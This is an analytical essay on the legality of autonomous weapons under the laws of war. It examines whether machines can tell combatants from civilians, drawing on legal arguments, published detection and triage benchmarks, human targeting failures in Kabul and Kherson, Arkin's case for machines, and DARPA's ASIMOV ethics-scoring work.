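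Sparrow considers four remedies: having the weapon ask a human controller for permission, restricting its targets or munitions, giving soldiers surrender beacons, and using the weapons only in certain domains. He doubts that any of these would fully solve the problem. He is less concerned about weapons on what he calls a tight leash, with little time between launch and impact. Soldiers also have hardly any chance to surrender to a missile in flight, but few people think this makes missiles unethical. A drone that hunts for hours gives its targets many chances to surrender, and it may fail to recognise when they do.

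The laws of war forbid denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that using a weapon against people when it can't recognise surrender or helplessness may break this rule, particularly in swarms or at scale, and it repeated the warning to states in August (ICRC, 2026). Wood partly agrees. He accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy fighter would be unlawful, so an autonomous weapon must either be minimally able to recognise people who are out of the fight or be used in a way, such as a single strike, that cannot hit people it has already wounded. This matters for the reported test near Bakhmut, whose organiser said that everything found in the area would be dead. Ten drones that each strike once may fit Wood's exception, but a larger force that kept returning until nothing moved would not, even with no civilians nearby.

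### The critics' argument

Critics use these difficulties to argue that fully autonomous weapons are unlawful. In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Every attack must distinguish lawful targets from people and objects that the law protects.
2. Autonomous weapons cannot reliably make this distinction.
3. Therefore, using them is unlawful.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) is the best-known version of this argument. It held that such weapons would be unable to sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians, especially in modern combat. When Human Rights Watch (2012) announced the report, it said the weapons would "inherently lack human qualities" that act as checks on the killing of civilians. In 2010, in a passage that Wood quotes, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote that no robot or AI system had the properties needed to tell combatants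 from civilians. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, argues that autonomous weapons already used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban environments, and so violate Articles 48 and 51.

Sharkey described what machines could not do in 2010, whereas Human Rights Watch predicted what machines would lack by their nature. An inability that engineers may one day overcome supports a ban until they do, but a permanent ban needs Human Rights Watch's stronger claim or a different argument. GIGA's paper calls the critics' challenges insurmountable in one place, but elsewhere it says that AI cannot yet fully replicate the judgement of trained soldiers and that this may soon change.

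The claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from lawful targets is not true of all of them. The usual definitions include guns that shoot down missiles, which have no civilian counterpart, and even Sparrow assumes that existing systems can tell a tank from a car. The claim is much more plausible for weapons that attack people, and most plausible in towns. GIGA concedes that demilitarised zones might be relatively straightforward, because they contain no civilians to confuse with targets. Its examples from the field support its conclusion only weakly. Its table of existing systems lists the two weapons it places in Ukraine, the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, as having a human in the loop, so they are not autonomous weapons by the definition it uses.

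Even if a drone cannot tell a soldier from a shopkeeper, it does not follow that using it is unlawful. That would also require assuming that an attack can distinguish soldiers from civilians only if the weapon can, and Wood rejects this assumption. Rifles, grenades and artillery shells cannot tell people apart either, but they are lawful because the law binds the attacker, and the soldiers who use them do the distinguishing. Article 51 forbids an attack that is not aimed at a specific military objective, or that uses a weapon which *cannot* be aimed at one or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. If a commander knows that a valley holds only enemy troops, a drone that attacks everyone there may be no more indiscriminate than a shell, provided it leaves people who surrender or lie wounded a chance to survive.

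This part of the reply is correct, and it defeats the argument in its general form. Wood extends it with an invented case. An enemy command centre in a city usually contains five to ten civilians, including cleaners and secretaries. An attacker can drop a bomb that kills everybody in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so Wood expects it to kill three to five civilians. If the target is important enough to make the bomb proportionate, Wood concludes that the law normally *requires* the attacker to use the drone instead.

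The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the secretary as a bystander, whereas the drone aims at her. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent, so the attacker is the commander, whose target is the command centre whichever weapon he picks. The disagreement is about what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack that must satisfy all the rules. By that standard, shooting the secretary looks like an attack on a civilian.

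Even if Wood is right about the building, the example may not apply to broader missions. The commander had already verified that the building was a military objective, and the drone stayed inside it. When a drone is ordered to clear a village, the targets are the individual people it shoots, and nobody has checked who they are.

Wood suggests that where fighters and civilians look alike, the software could treat everyone as a civilian until it has conclusive evidence of hostile acts. It would mostly check whether people are armed and whether they are pointing their weapons at friendly troops or protected people. Wood accepts that such a program would miss lookouts and people phoning in mortar fire. It would correctly spare the farmer as long as his rifle stayed on his back, but it might still shoot the child.

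### Verifying a target that nobody has picked yet

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must take every feasible step to check that the target is lawful. The British military manual applies this duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier opening fire on his own initiative. An early draft of the protocol would have required attackers to *ensure* that targets were military. Britain objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and states agreed to require only what is feasible. An attacker who takes every feasible step and still hits an unlawful target has therefore not broken this rule.

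Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular person or object about to be hit. Besides establishing that rocket launchers are military objectives, somebody or something must establish that the shape on the screen is a launcher and not a lorry. War-crimes judges have reasoned similarly. In the Strugar case, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the trial chamber looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the Dragomir Milošević case, the appeals chamber refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place. That ruling casts doubt on whether an attacker can meet the duty just by marking out an area on a map.

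Sari therefore concludes that a commander cannot finish verifying when he launches a weapon that picks its own targets, because there is no particular target to verify yet. People can settle the legal category beforehand, as they do for the Harpy, but the weapon has to do the rest of the verification. The Harpy has relatively little to do because it detects the hostile signal that makes a radar a target. A weapon that matches camera images against learned features relies on a proxy, and its reliability depends on how closely the proxy follows the legal category. The match can be poor when the targets are people, because sensors cannot detect combatant status, only things that often go with it, such as camouflage cloth and rifles.

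The ICRC holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since no human intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, the commander must first assess every strike it might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. Sari replies that this standard, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not believe. He thinks the law permits machines to carry out any part of verification that they can do well enough. Software that holds fire when its confidence is too low applies the presumption of civilian status just as a cautious soldier does. But people must check the target themselves where they could feasibly do so more reliably than the machine, unless the delay would cause too great a military disadvantage.

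Sari reads the text more accurately, since it never says that a human must perform each step. But his dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because if everything that could trigger a weapon is a lawful target, as with a system that reacts only to incoming missiles, a commander who has checked the whole set has in practice checked each member. The two positions differ when the set includes people, because a person's status can change after launch. The ICRC concludes that nobody should use autonomous weapons against people, while on Sari's view their use depends on whether the machine can detect the change.

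### Areas that do not stay empty

Wood's case is strongest for an area that holds only enemy fighters. Critics answer that such areas don't stay that way. The ICRC warns that a commander's assessment is more likely to go out of date as the area grows, the operation gets longer and the situation becomes less stable.

A rough calculation shows how quickly civilians can enter an evacuated area. Suppose that, on average, one civilian wanders into each square kilometre every 50 hours, independently of the others. The chance that nobody comes is *e* raised to minus the expected number of arrivals, which is the rate multiplied by the area and the time. If a drone searches one square kilometre for half an hour, the expected number is 0.01, and the chance of at least one arrival is about 1%. If a group of drones holds 20 square kilometres for 12 hours, the expected number is 4.8, and the chance is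 about 99%. The numbers are made up, and real civilians travel in families and along roads. But under similar assumptions, an area that is safe to treat as empty for a short search may not be safe to treat as empty overnight.

General orders tend to increase both the area and the time in which a weapon may attack. "Keep this road closed tonight" covers everyone who may come along the road until morning, including people who had no reason to be there when the commander checked.

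Such an order also changes the kind of target. Under the law, some objects, such as tanks and military radars, are military by nature and rarely change status. Others, such as a hotel housing troops or a civilian car carrying soldiers to the front, are military only because of how the enemy uses them or plans to use them. The ICRC regards this second group as much riskier for autonomous weapons, since the status of these objects can change quickly and may depend on the enemy's intentions. Most of what might threaten a closed road at night belongs to this group, such as a van that could be carrying ammunition or a family.

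Wood would probably not defend every such order. He grants that an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area could endanger large areas, and his defence requires a commander who can reasonably assess the consequences of the launch. On Sari's reading, a broad general order could still be lawful if the machines checked each target at the moment of attack and held fire when unsure. But the commander would then be relying on the machines' ability to identify lawful targets, and could no longer make up for a lack of that ability by choosing an empty valley.

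## How well machines tell combatants from civilians

Telling combatants from civilians takes several skills, which researchers mostly test one at a time. A drone has to detect a person, recognise a uniform or a weapon, work out whose side the person is on, determine whether he is doing anything hostile, and recognise when he is surrendering or badly hurt. Many published results cover the detection of people and vehicles, but very few cover surrender. Most of the results come from universities and research institutes. Armed forces rarely publish theirs, so the best military software may perform much better than the published results suggest.

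### What a recognition score measures

Suppose that a system looks at a crowd and flags the people it takes for combatants. Three numbers describe how well it does:

- *Recall* is the share of the combatants present that the system flags.
- *Precision* is the share of the people it flags who really are combatants.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of the civilians present that it wrongly flags.

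Recall and the false-positive rate describe the software under given conditions. Precision also depends on the proportion of combatants among the people present, so a system that does well on the first two measures can still have low precision. For example, a system might find 95% of combatants and wrongly flag 2% of civilians in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Village with 50 combatants | Front line with 950 combatants |
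|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 47.5 | 902.5 |
| Civilians flagged | 19 | 1 |
| Everyone flagged | about 67 | about 904 |
| Civilians among those flagged | 29% | about 1 in 900 |

In general, if *p* is the share of combatants in the crowd, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of flagged people who are civilians is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The software is identical in both columns, but the village has 19 times as many civilians it could wrongly flag and far fewer combatants it could correctly flag, so civilians make up a larger share of the people flagged there.

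In the village, 71% of the people flagged are combatants, so a flag alone would meet Norway's legal standard for cases of doubt, which requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful. It would hardly meet the "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain require. On the front line a flag is very strong evidence, but each of the 50 civilians there still has a 2% risk of being wrongly flagged.

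Developers can cut false positives by having the software flag people only when it is more confident, but then it misses more combatants. To reduce the civilian share of people flagged in the village to 1% without missing more combatants, they would need to lower the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

Researchers who test object detectors rarely report the false-positive rate, because a detector searches a whole picture and nobody can count all the places where it correctly found no soldier. They usually report *average precision* instead, which averages the precision over different levels of recall. A detection normally counts as correct only if the box the software draws overlaps sufficiently with the box a human annotator drew. Average precision is useful for comparing detectors, but a commander can't work out from it how many civilians a drone would attack.

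### Finding people, uniforms and weapons

One of the more realistic recent tests used footage that no public model could have seen in training. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames from a French military site and a Norwegian test area, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The best model reached an average precision of 29.3% for people and vehicles together. Scores depended heavily on how large the target appeared. On a stricter version of the score, every unmodified model scored at least 58% on people who appeared large in the picture. No model scored above 10% on small objects (under about 32 by 32 pixels) seen from the air.

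These numbers look worse than they are. An average precision of 29.3% does not mean that the model missed seven people in ten, and some detections of tanks scored lower because the software's box left out the barrel. More importantly, none of the models had trained on military images. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one model's score on aerial images from 17.5% to 27.1%, and more suitable footage would presumably raise it further. The study is therefore weak evidence about what an army could achieve with its own data, but better evidence that a developer can't simply mount a good civilian detector on a drone and expect it to detect people at a distance.

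Posture also affects whether a machine detects a person. In simulated search-and-rescue scenes where people showed no typical human shape, *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) reports an average precision of 53.8% for the best ordinary detector and 93.5% for a method that looks for the way clothing reflects light at different wavelengths. Missing a person makes them safer if the drone attacks only people it detects, but may kill them if the drone is supposed to hold fire when people are near a vehicle. Detecting clothing also doesn't establish whether the wearer is a combatant or a civilian.

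Recognising a soldier is a different task from finding a person, and the public data on it are incomplete. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small, fast detector on 1,700 drone images labelled with seven classes, including soldiers, tanks and radars. They made four versions of the images to imitate greyscale, thermal, night-vision and slightly foggy pictures, and trained the detector separately on each. Across all seven classes, precision ranged from 0.62 to 0.75 and recall from 0.56 to 0.67, which means the detector missed 33% to 44% of the objects.

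But the dataset has no class for civilians. Labelling a farmer as a soldier would have lowered the detector's precision, but the results can't be used to estimate how often it would make that mistake in a village. Datasets of real images that label both soldiers and civilians seem to be either very rare or unpublished. The thermal and night pictures are also recoloured versions of ordinary photographs, and recolouring can't reproduce what a heat sensor would detect. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against the claim that drones can't tell soldiers from civilians, because it didn't test this.

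Weapon detectors have the opposite problem, because researchers build them with innocent people in mind. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a detector for security cameras built on 14,336 images. Some of the images show harmless hand-held objects, and the training penalises the software for detecting weapons in them. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking a child's toy gun or a cleaner's mop for a weapon, although a toy gun may resemble a rifle more closely than a phone resembles a pistol. Security cameras also tend to be much closer to people than drones are, so success with a security camera would not carry over to a drone. In places where civilians carry rifles, even a perfect weapon detector would flag them.

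Nearly all of these tests used detectors small enough to run on a drone. Large models that process pictures and text together may be much better at interpreting a scene, and Liezenga and colleagues describe them as an underexplored direction. The scores above may therefore understate what AI can do in December 2026.

### Sides, intentions and surrender

Armed forces have long used coded radio signals to recognise their own aircraft. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but silence doesn't show that it's hostile, because its radio equipment may have failed or it may be civilian. The same is true of people on the ground, so identifying friendly forces helps prevent friendly fire but doesn't distinguish enemies from civilians.

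Software can tell combatants from civilians, at least in simulation. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the ethical performance of autonomous systems, tested a virtual quadcopter searching for military assets such as a mobile radar. The quadcopter classified both enemies and civilian bystanders well across several levels of difficulty. The weakness of such a test is that the simulation's designers decide what an enemy looks like. Better image recognition also can't show whether a man without a uniform belongs to an armed group, so Israel's Lavender system reportedly estimates membership from surveillance data instead.

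Hostile intent doesn't show in a photograph either, so the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to infer it from behaviour. Its *URSA* programme (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy) aimed to identify hostile people in towns before American troops encountered them. Drones and other sensors would record how people respond to events around them, including events the system creates (GCN, 2018). If a loudspeaker warned people away from a base, for instance, most would presumably turn back, and anyone who kept walking would deserve a closer look. *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) lists the four companies that worked on the first phase: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology.

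DARPA's description of URSA contains no accuracy figures, so it's hard to know how well the idea worked. The person who keeps walking might be deaf, terrified, or unable to understand the announcement. His reaction is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to watch, but a poor one for deciding whom to kill. URSA left the final decision about any response to people.

No published test seems to report error rates for recognizing surrender. Wood cites reports about South Korean sentry guns, but these are not measurements. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is similarly hopeful. It says that recognizing protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and people who are out of the fight ranges from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". It also shows a standard detector identifying the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital.

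Recognizing a protective emblem is easier than identifying a protected person without one. Most protected people don't wear an emblem, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out, so software would have to work out their status from their injuries, posture and surroundings. It would also have to tell a wounded man lying still from a soldier lying in ambush.

Rescue robots offer some indirect evidence about how well machines recognize injuries. In a DARPA competition, robots had up to thirty minutes to find casualties and assess them without touching them. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) reports one team's results for 20 simulated casualties, who were volunteers and medical mannequins. The team's robot had to assess nine things about each one, such as bleeding, breathing and alertness.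 Its separate vision programs got 14% of the 180 assessments right, partly because sensors kept failing. When the team added a model of how injuries and symptoms go together, based on rules from emergency medics, the figure rose to 53%.

Even after this impressive gain, the robot was right about severe bleeding in only 12 of 20 cases, with two possible answers. It was right about whether the person could move normally in 8 of 20. Of the robot's assessments, this one is closest to the legal test of being unable to defend oneself. The team finished fourth of eleven in the competition's first round, so other teams may well have done better, then or since.

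A higher figure, 85.7% accuracy in recognising people's actions, comes from *ATRACT* (2026), a system that helps medics assess casualties remotely. It combines drone video with readings from sensors on the body. Its developers had no realistic heart and breathing data from injured people, so they adapted other recordings. They describe the system as still limited for battlefield use. An autonomous weapon would also need to recognise wounded enemy soldiers, who would not be wearing the army's sensors.

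### How much testing reliability needs

A test on a few hundred people, even with no errors, is far too small to show that a drone wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 10,000, because a drone with a much higher error rate could easily get the same result.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An error-free run rules out, at 95% confidence, any error rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So 150 error-free trials show a rate below 2%, but showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the system makes one error, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

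The trials have to be independent, and each has to involve a civilian whom the system could have flagged. Consecutive frames of the same woman crossing a road count as roughly one trial. The 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used came from 80 videos. If each video counts as a single trial, a perfect score on all of them would have shown only that the error rate was below about 4%. For the 20 casualties in the DARPA competition, the figure is about 14%.

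A low average error rate can also hide a group of people whom the system always gets wrong. Suppose one civilian in 10,000 is a shepherd with a long staff, and the software flags every shepherd as a combatant but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate would be only 1 in 10,000, but any shepherd it saw could be killed. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that finding such patterns still takes slow manual inspection of the errors. They tried using a model that handles both images and text to sort a classifier's mistakes into groups and describe each group. The model found the flaws they had planted in a set of non-military images. On military images, it grouped pictures by their surroundings, and its descriptions of different groups overlapped.

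### When the battlefield stops resembling the test

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the trials resemble the situations in which the weapon will operate. A developer can always run more trials, but making them resemble those situations is much harder.

Weather is the most familiar problem. Fog, rain and low light change how everything looks, and Shuvo and colleagues' detector had its lowest recall, 0.56, on images with mild fog, blur and altered contrast, even though it had trained on such images. A change of surroundings can also cause errors, because a detector may learn to associate soldiers with the mud and trees in its training pictures and then do badly in a town or a desert. Researchers call this kind of change a *domain shift*.

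Camouflage can make a detector less accurate even when the vehicle is in plain view. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle from 360 photographs without camouflage. They then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles, mostly close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly, and it performed substantially worse. Adding artificial camouflage to the training photographs raised its scores by between 4 and 20 points, depending on the type of camouflage. Part of the drop therefore came from the lack of camouflage in the original training photographs, rather than from the vehicles being hard to see.

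This is encouraging for developers, who can fix a failure once they know about it. But Stein and colleagues knew which change to prepare for, whereas in a war the enemy decides what changes. Soldiers who know that drones are looking for certain features have good reason to stop displaying them, or to display them misleadingly. Once they do, an error rate measured earlier is out of date, because ordinary statistics assumes that nobody is choosing the next trial to make the system fail.

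Civilians also change how they look and behave, usually for reasons unrelated to the software. They put on old army jackets in winter, flee in convoys, or carry long objects they didn't carry in peacetime. An army could reduce the problem by testing the drones in the district and season in which it will use them, and by retesting often. It could also use them only in areas that closely match the tests, but that would rule out many places where it might want them.

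### How often people get it wrong

Soldiers do not have to pass 30,000 trials before they receive a rifle, and the law does not expect them to be infallible. So it matters how well people tell combatants from civilians.

Psychologists have studied a simple version of this task in people since 2002, when Joshua Correll and colleagues published *The Police Officer's Dilemma*. Players of a video game saw men holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or wallet, and had about a second to decide whether to shoot. They shot some of the unarmed men, and shot those who were black more often than those who were white. In later work, Denver police officers did better than other residents of the area. These experiments show that people make such mistakes under time pressure, that expectations influence the mistakes, and that training probably helps. They don't measure how often infantry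 would make these mistakes in a village, just as a detector's score on a set of photographs doesn't measure how often it would make them there.

People also make mistakes when they have time and are not in danger. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American forces followed a white Toyota around the city by drone for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. They killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi. The analysts could clearly see Ahmadi loading containers, which were probably full of water, but took them for explosives. The US military later admitted that it had been wrong about the car, and an Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, among other things.

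*They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concluded that Russian drone operators had systematically attacked people they could see were civilians in Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro River from Russian positions. Investigators interviewed 91 residents and examined more than 300 videos. Most of the videos were daylight footage from the drones' own cameras that channels linked to the military units had posted online. In one attack, two drones approached a 47-year-old woman who was walking her dog. She tried to hide under a bush, and they dropped explosives on both sides of her. Operators also attacked ambulances. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured in the area between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

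The Commission found that these attacks amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity, and that the forces carried them out under an organisational policy. It could not corroborate Russian allegations of similar attacks by Ukraine because Russia did not cooperate. In October 2025, it told the United Nations that the same pattern covered a wider area.

People failed to spare civilians in both Kabul and Kherson, but for different reasons. Better recognition might have saved Ahmadi's family in Kabul, but it would not have saved the people in Kherson, because the operators had already recognised them as civilians.

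### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that failures like these are a reason to develop autonomous weapons. The fullest short version is by Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, an essay from around 2013. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers have always committed atrocities and made fatal mistakes, and training and law have not stopped them.
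2. Many of the causes are human ones, such as fear, anger, revenge, exhaustion, and the habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts expectations.
3. Machines need not have these weaknesses, and they may eventually have better sensors and combine information faster.
4. Therefore machines could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.
5. If they do, using them would save civilian lives, and there may even be a moral duty to use them.

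There is decent evidence for the first two steps. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) describes an army medical survey in which troops who were stressed, angry or grieving were more likely to say they had mistreated noncombatants. In the US Army's 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, 17% said all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Arkin's example of ignoring evidence is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's instruments recorded it climbing.

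Arkin's best argument for the third step is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, because he could be killed if he waits. A robot can wait, and if waiting is a mistake, the army loses a robot. In another of his examples, a robot pilot finds a tank beside a cemetery full of mourners, holds its fire, and later attacks a different tank in the open.

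Arkin wrote that machines would outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow situations, so people who cite him as proof that robots are already more humane than soldiers have misread him. The profound problems he listed as still unsolved include telling targets apart on the battlefield and recognising people who are out of the fight. He supported a moratorium until autonomous weapons met international standards, and elsewhere wrote that he was not averse to a ban if they could not reduce civilian casualties.

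The argument is weakest where it infers better behaviour from the absence of human failings. Calmness does not help a drone detect whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake. Machines can also make mistakes like the *Vincennes* crew's. Stein and colleagues note that detectors come to rely on visual shortcuts, features that happened to go with an object in the training pictures but don't elsewhere. A detector that associates soldiers with trees can be as wrong as a crew that expects an attack. A thousand drones may run that detector and make the same mistake, whereas a soldier who misjudges somebody may be next to one who sees things differently.

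People also decide how certain the software must be before it fires. It can hold fire when it is unsure, but then it misses more combatants, so an army that is losing ground has a strong reason to lower the required certainty. The drones in the reported test near Bakhmut had no need to protect themselves, but this did not make them more cautious.

Kherson is the hardest case for Arkin because the Commission attributed the attacks there to a policy. According to one of the Russian posts about a "red zone", "any movement is a target". An autonomous drone would not enjoy chasing a woman with a dog, which fits Arkin's argument, but it could easily follow that rule, with no operator who might refuse. Machines might therefore reduce crimes that soldiers commit against orders but make it easier to carry out crimes that commanders order. Arkin's own list of counter-arguments includes the military's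 possible reluctance to give robots the right to refuse an order.

Finally, Arkin compares a robot with a soldier who is in danger. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone is already out of danger, so part of the robot's advantage doesn't require autonomy. The pilot could also use the same recognition software to warn him of a child or a raised hand. A fair test would compare the machine alone with a pilot who has this software, as well as with a soldier in danger. If jamming makes remote control impossible, it still matters how the machine compares with other available weapons.

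If a machine killed fewer civilians than the people who would otherwise do the job, that would still be a strong reason to use it. But nobody seems to have published a test comparing soldiers and machines on the same realistic scenes, so no measurement supports the claim that machines are better at telling combatants from civilians today, or the claim that they're worse in every setting.

### DARPA's attempt to score ethical behaviour

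Any such comparison would need an agreed way to score the machines. DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, is an attempt to create one. It funds benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it, and does not build weapons. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." One contractor, CoVar, was to build prototype software for exploring variations of a scenario as its ethical difficulty increases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

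In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a scale for rating the planned use of a weapon. A score of 0 means the use is illegal, 1 means it barely complies with the law in a military lawyer's judgement, and higher numbers mean it does better than the law requires. Letters can record further merits, such as actively trying to reduce harm to civilians. Their example is a drone that finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a lone taxi.

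But the drone has already identified the convoy correctly when the example begins. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) openly makes the same assumption, giving its imaginary weapon a trusted system for recognising and tracking targets. This is a legitimate way to isolate a problem, since a weapon that recognises everything can still choose badly. It also means a high ethical score on such a test would not show whether the weapon can tell a convoy of soldiers from one of refugees.

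*REBAR* covers both recognition and choice, and it almost certainly came out of ASIMOV. Diller and colleagues acknowledge DARPA funding, and several of them work for Kitware, which leads one of the ASIMOV teams (Kitware, 2024). Duality AI supplies that team with the simulator *REBAR* uses (Duality AI, 2025). The benchmark breaks broad principles such as reliability down into 135 things a computer can check. It generates many versions of a mission, with different weather, hiding places or numbers of bystanders, and records how often the system passes each check and how difficult the conditions were.

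A system's score on a run is the difficulty of the easiest check it passed, so failing an easy check can raise the score. In the worked example, a system that passes one check of difficulty 30 and another of difficulty 80 scores 30, but if it fails the easier one, it scores 80. A separate confidence figure then drops from 100% to 50%, which shows the failure, so anyone who relies on these scores has to read both numbers.

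Diller and colleagues ran their virtual quadcopter through 215 versions of a search mission. It found its targets, told enemies from bystanders and usually completed the mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians close by, even in the easiest versions, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The result shows that software can be good at recognising civilians and still fail to take account of them. The quadcopter ran a fairly simple search program, so other machines might still learn to hold back when civilians are near.

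## How a machine turns a general order into an operation

Diller and colleagues tested a virtual quadcopter that had one job, searching an area and marking what it found. A person or machine given a general order has to work out which jobs it involves, and much of the software now in development copies how human subordinates do this.

### What a subordinate adds to an order

Western armies call the practice *mission command*. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and they decide how. Historians usually trace it to the Prussian army, which gave its officers more freedom after Napoleon defeated it badly in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, wanted orders to contain only what subordinates could not decide for themselves. Plans usually had to change after the first serious fight, and a messenger might need hours to ride to headquarters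 and back. The American and British armies adopted the idea in the 1980s.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design for planning software that follows the same steps as an army staff. Planning starts from the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, which for a brigade are the division and corps commanders. The next step is to identify the specified tasks, which are stated in the written order, and the inferred tasks, which are not stated but are necessary for the mission. Software can extract the intent and the specified tasks from the text of the order. The inferred tasks come from the commander's judgement, and the design calls for more precision in this phase than in any other.

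Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to "keep this road closed until dawn, do not fire north of the river", and adds that engineers are repairing a bridge farther south and need a quiet night. A competent lieutenant will probably also do things the order doesn't mention, such as watching the farm track that rejoins the road behind the roadblock, finding somewhere for drivers to turn round, and leaving a gap for ambulances. The order also doesn't mention enemy troops coming down the river in boats, but its purpose is to protect the engineers, so the lieutenant should at least raise the alarm if that happens.

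The captain can leave so much out because the two officers have trained together and share a lot of unwritten knowledge. US Army doctrine lists competence and mutual trust as the first two of its seven principles of mission command. A machine has none of this background unless its makers supply it. Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text, have absorbed some of it. They can usually explain why an ambulance should be allowed to pass, but they may not apply that reasoning to a blurred shape on a thermal camera.

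### The road order, step by step

Now suppose the captain gives the same order to a mixed group of drones and ground robots. Designs differ, but nearly all such systems need to do seven things.

The software must extract a goal, some limits and any priorities from the order. The limits are easier, since a river is a line on a map and dawn has a time. Even they leave gaps, such as whether a drone may fly north of the river to look around, or fire from the north bank at a truck on the south bank. The goal is much harder, because "closed" could mean closed to enemy military vehicles, to all vehicles, or to people on foot too. There is no particular target yet, but the software's reading of the goal sets the target profile, unless it repeats that reading to the captain and waits for approval.

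It then uses maps, camera views and reports to work out where the road runs, what is moving, which vehicles are friendly and how much charge each drone has. An order makes sense only with this knowledge of the situation. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan ordered the British cavalry to stop the Russians carrying away some guns. He could see the guns from his hilltop, but the cavalry's commander, down in the valley, could not tell which ones he meant. The Light Brigade charged the wrong guns, and about 110 of its some 670 men died.

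Third, the machine splits the goal into tasks. To close the road, it might watch both approaches and the farm track, park a robot across the tarmac as a barrier, keep one armed drone ready, and swap drones as their batteries run down. The plan also needs rules on force. "Warn, then block, then strike only armed vehicles" and "strike whatever passes the barrier" both keep the road closed, but they put very different people in danger. This step therefore narrows or widens the class of possible targets set when the order was interpreted.

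The fourth job is to assign tasks to vehicles. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten tasks to ten vehicles, one each (10 × 9 × 8 and so on), and simply sending the closest vehicle to each task can work badly. Say drone A is one minute from the barrier and two minutes from the farm track, while drone B is two minutes from the barrier and ten from the track. Sending A to the barrier because it is closest leaves B with a ten-minute flight to the track. Sending B to the barrier and A to the track puts both in place within two minutes. Ordinary optimisation software has solved this kind of problem well for decades. Assignment may decide whether the vehicle that meets a van carries a loudspeaker or a bomb, although it doesn't pick a target.

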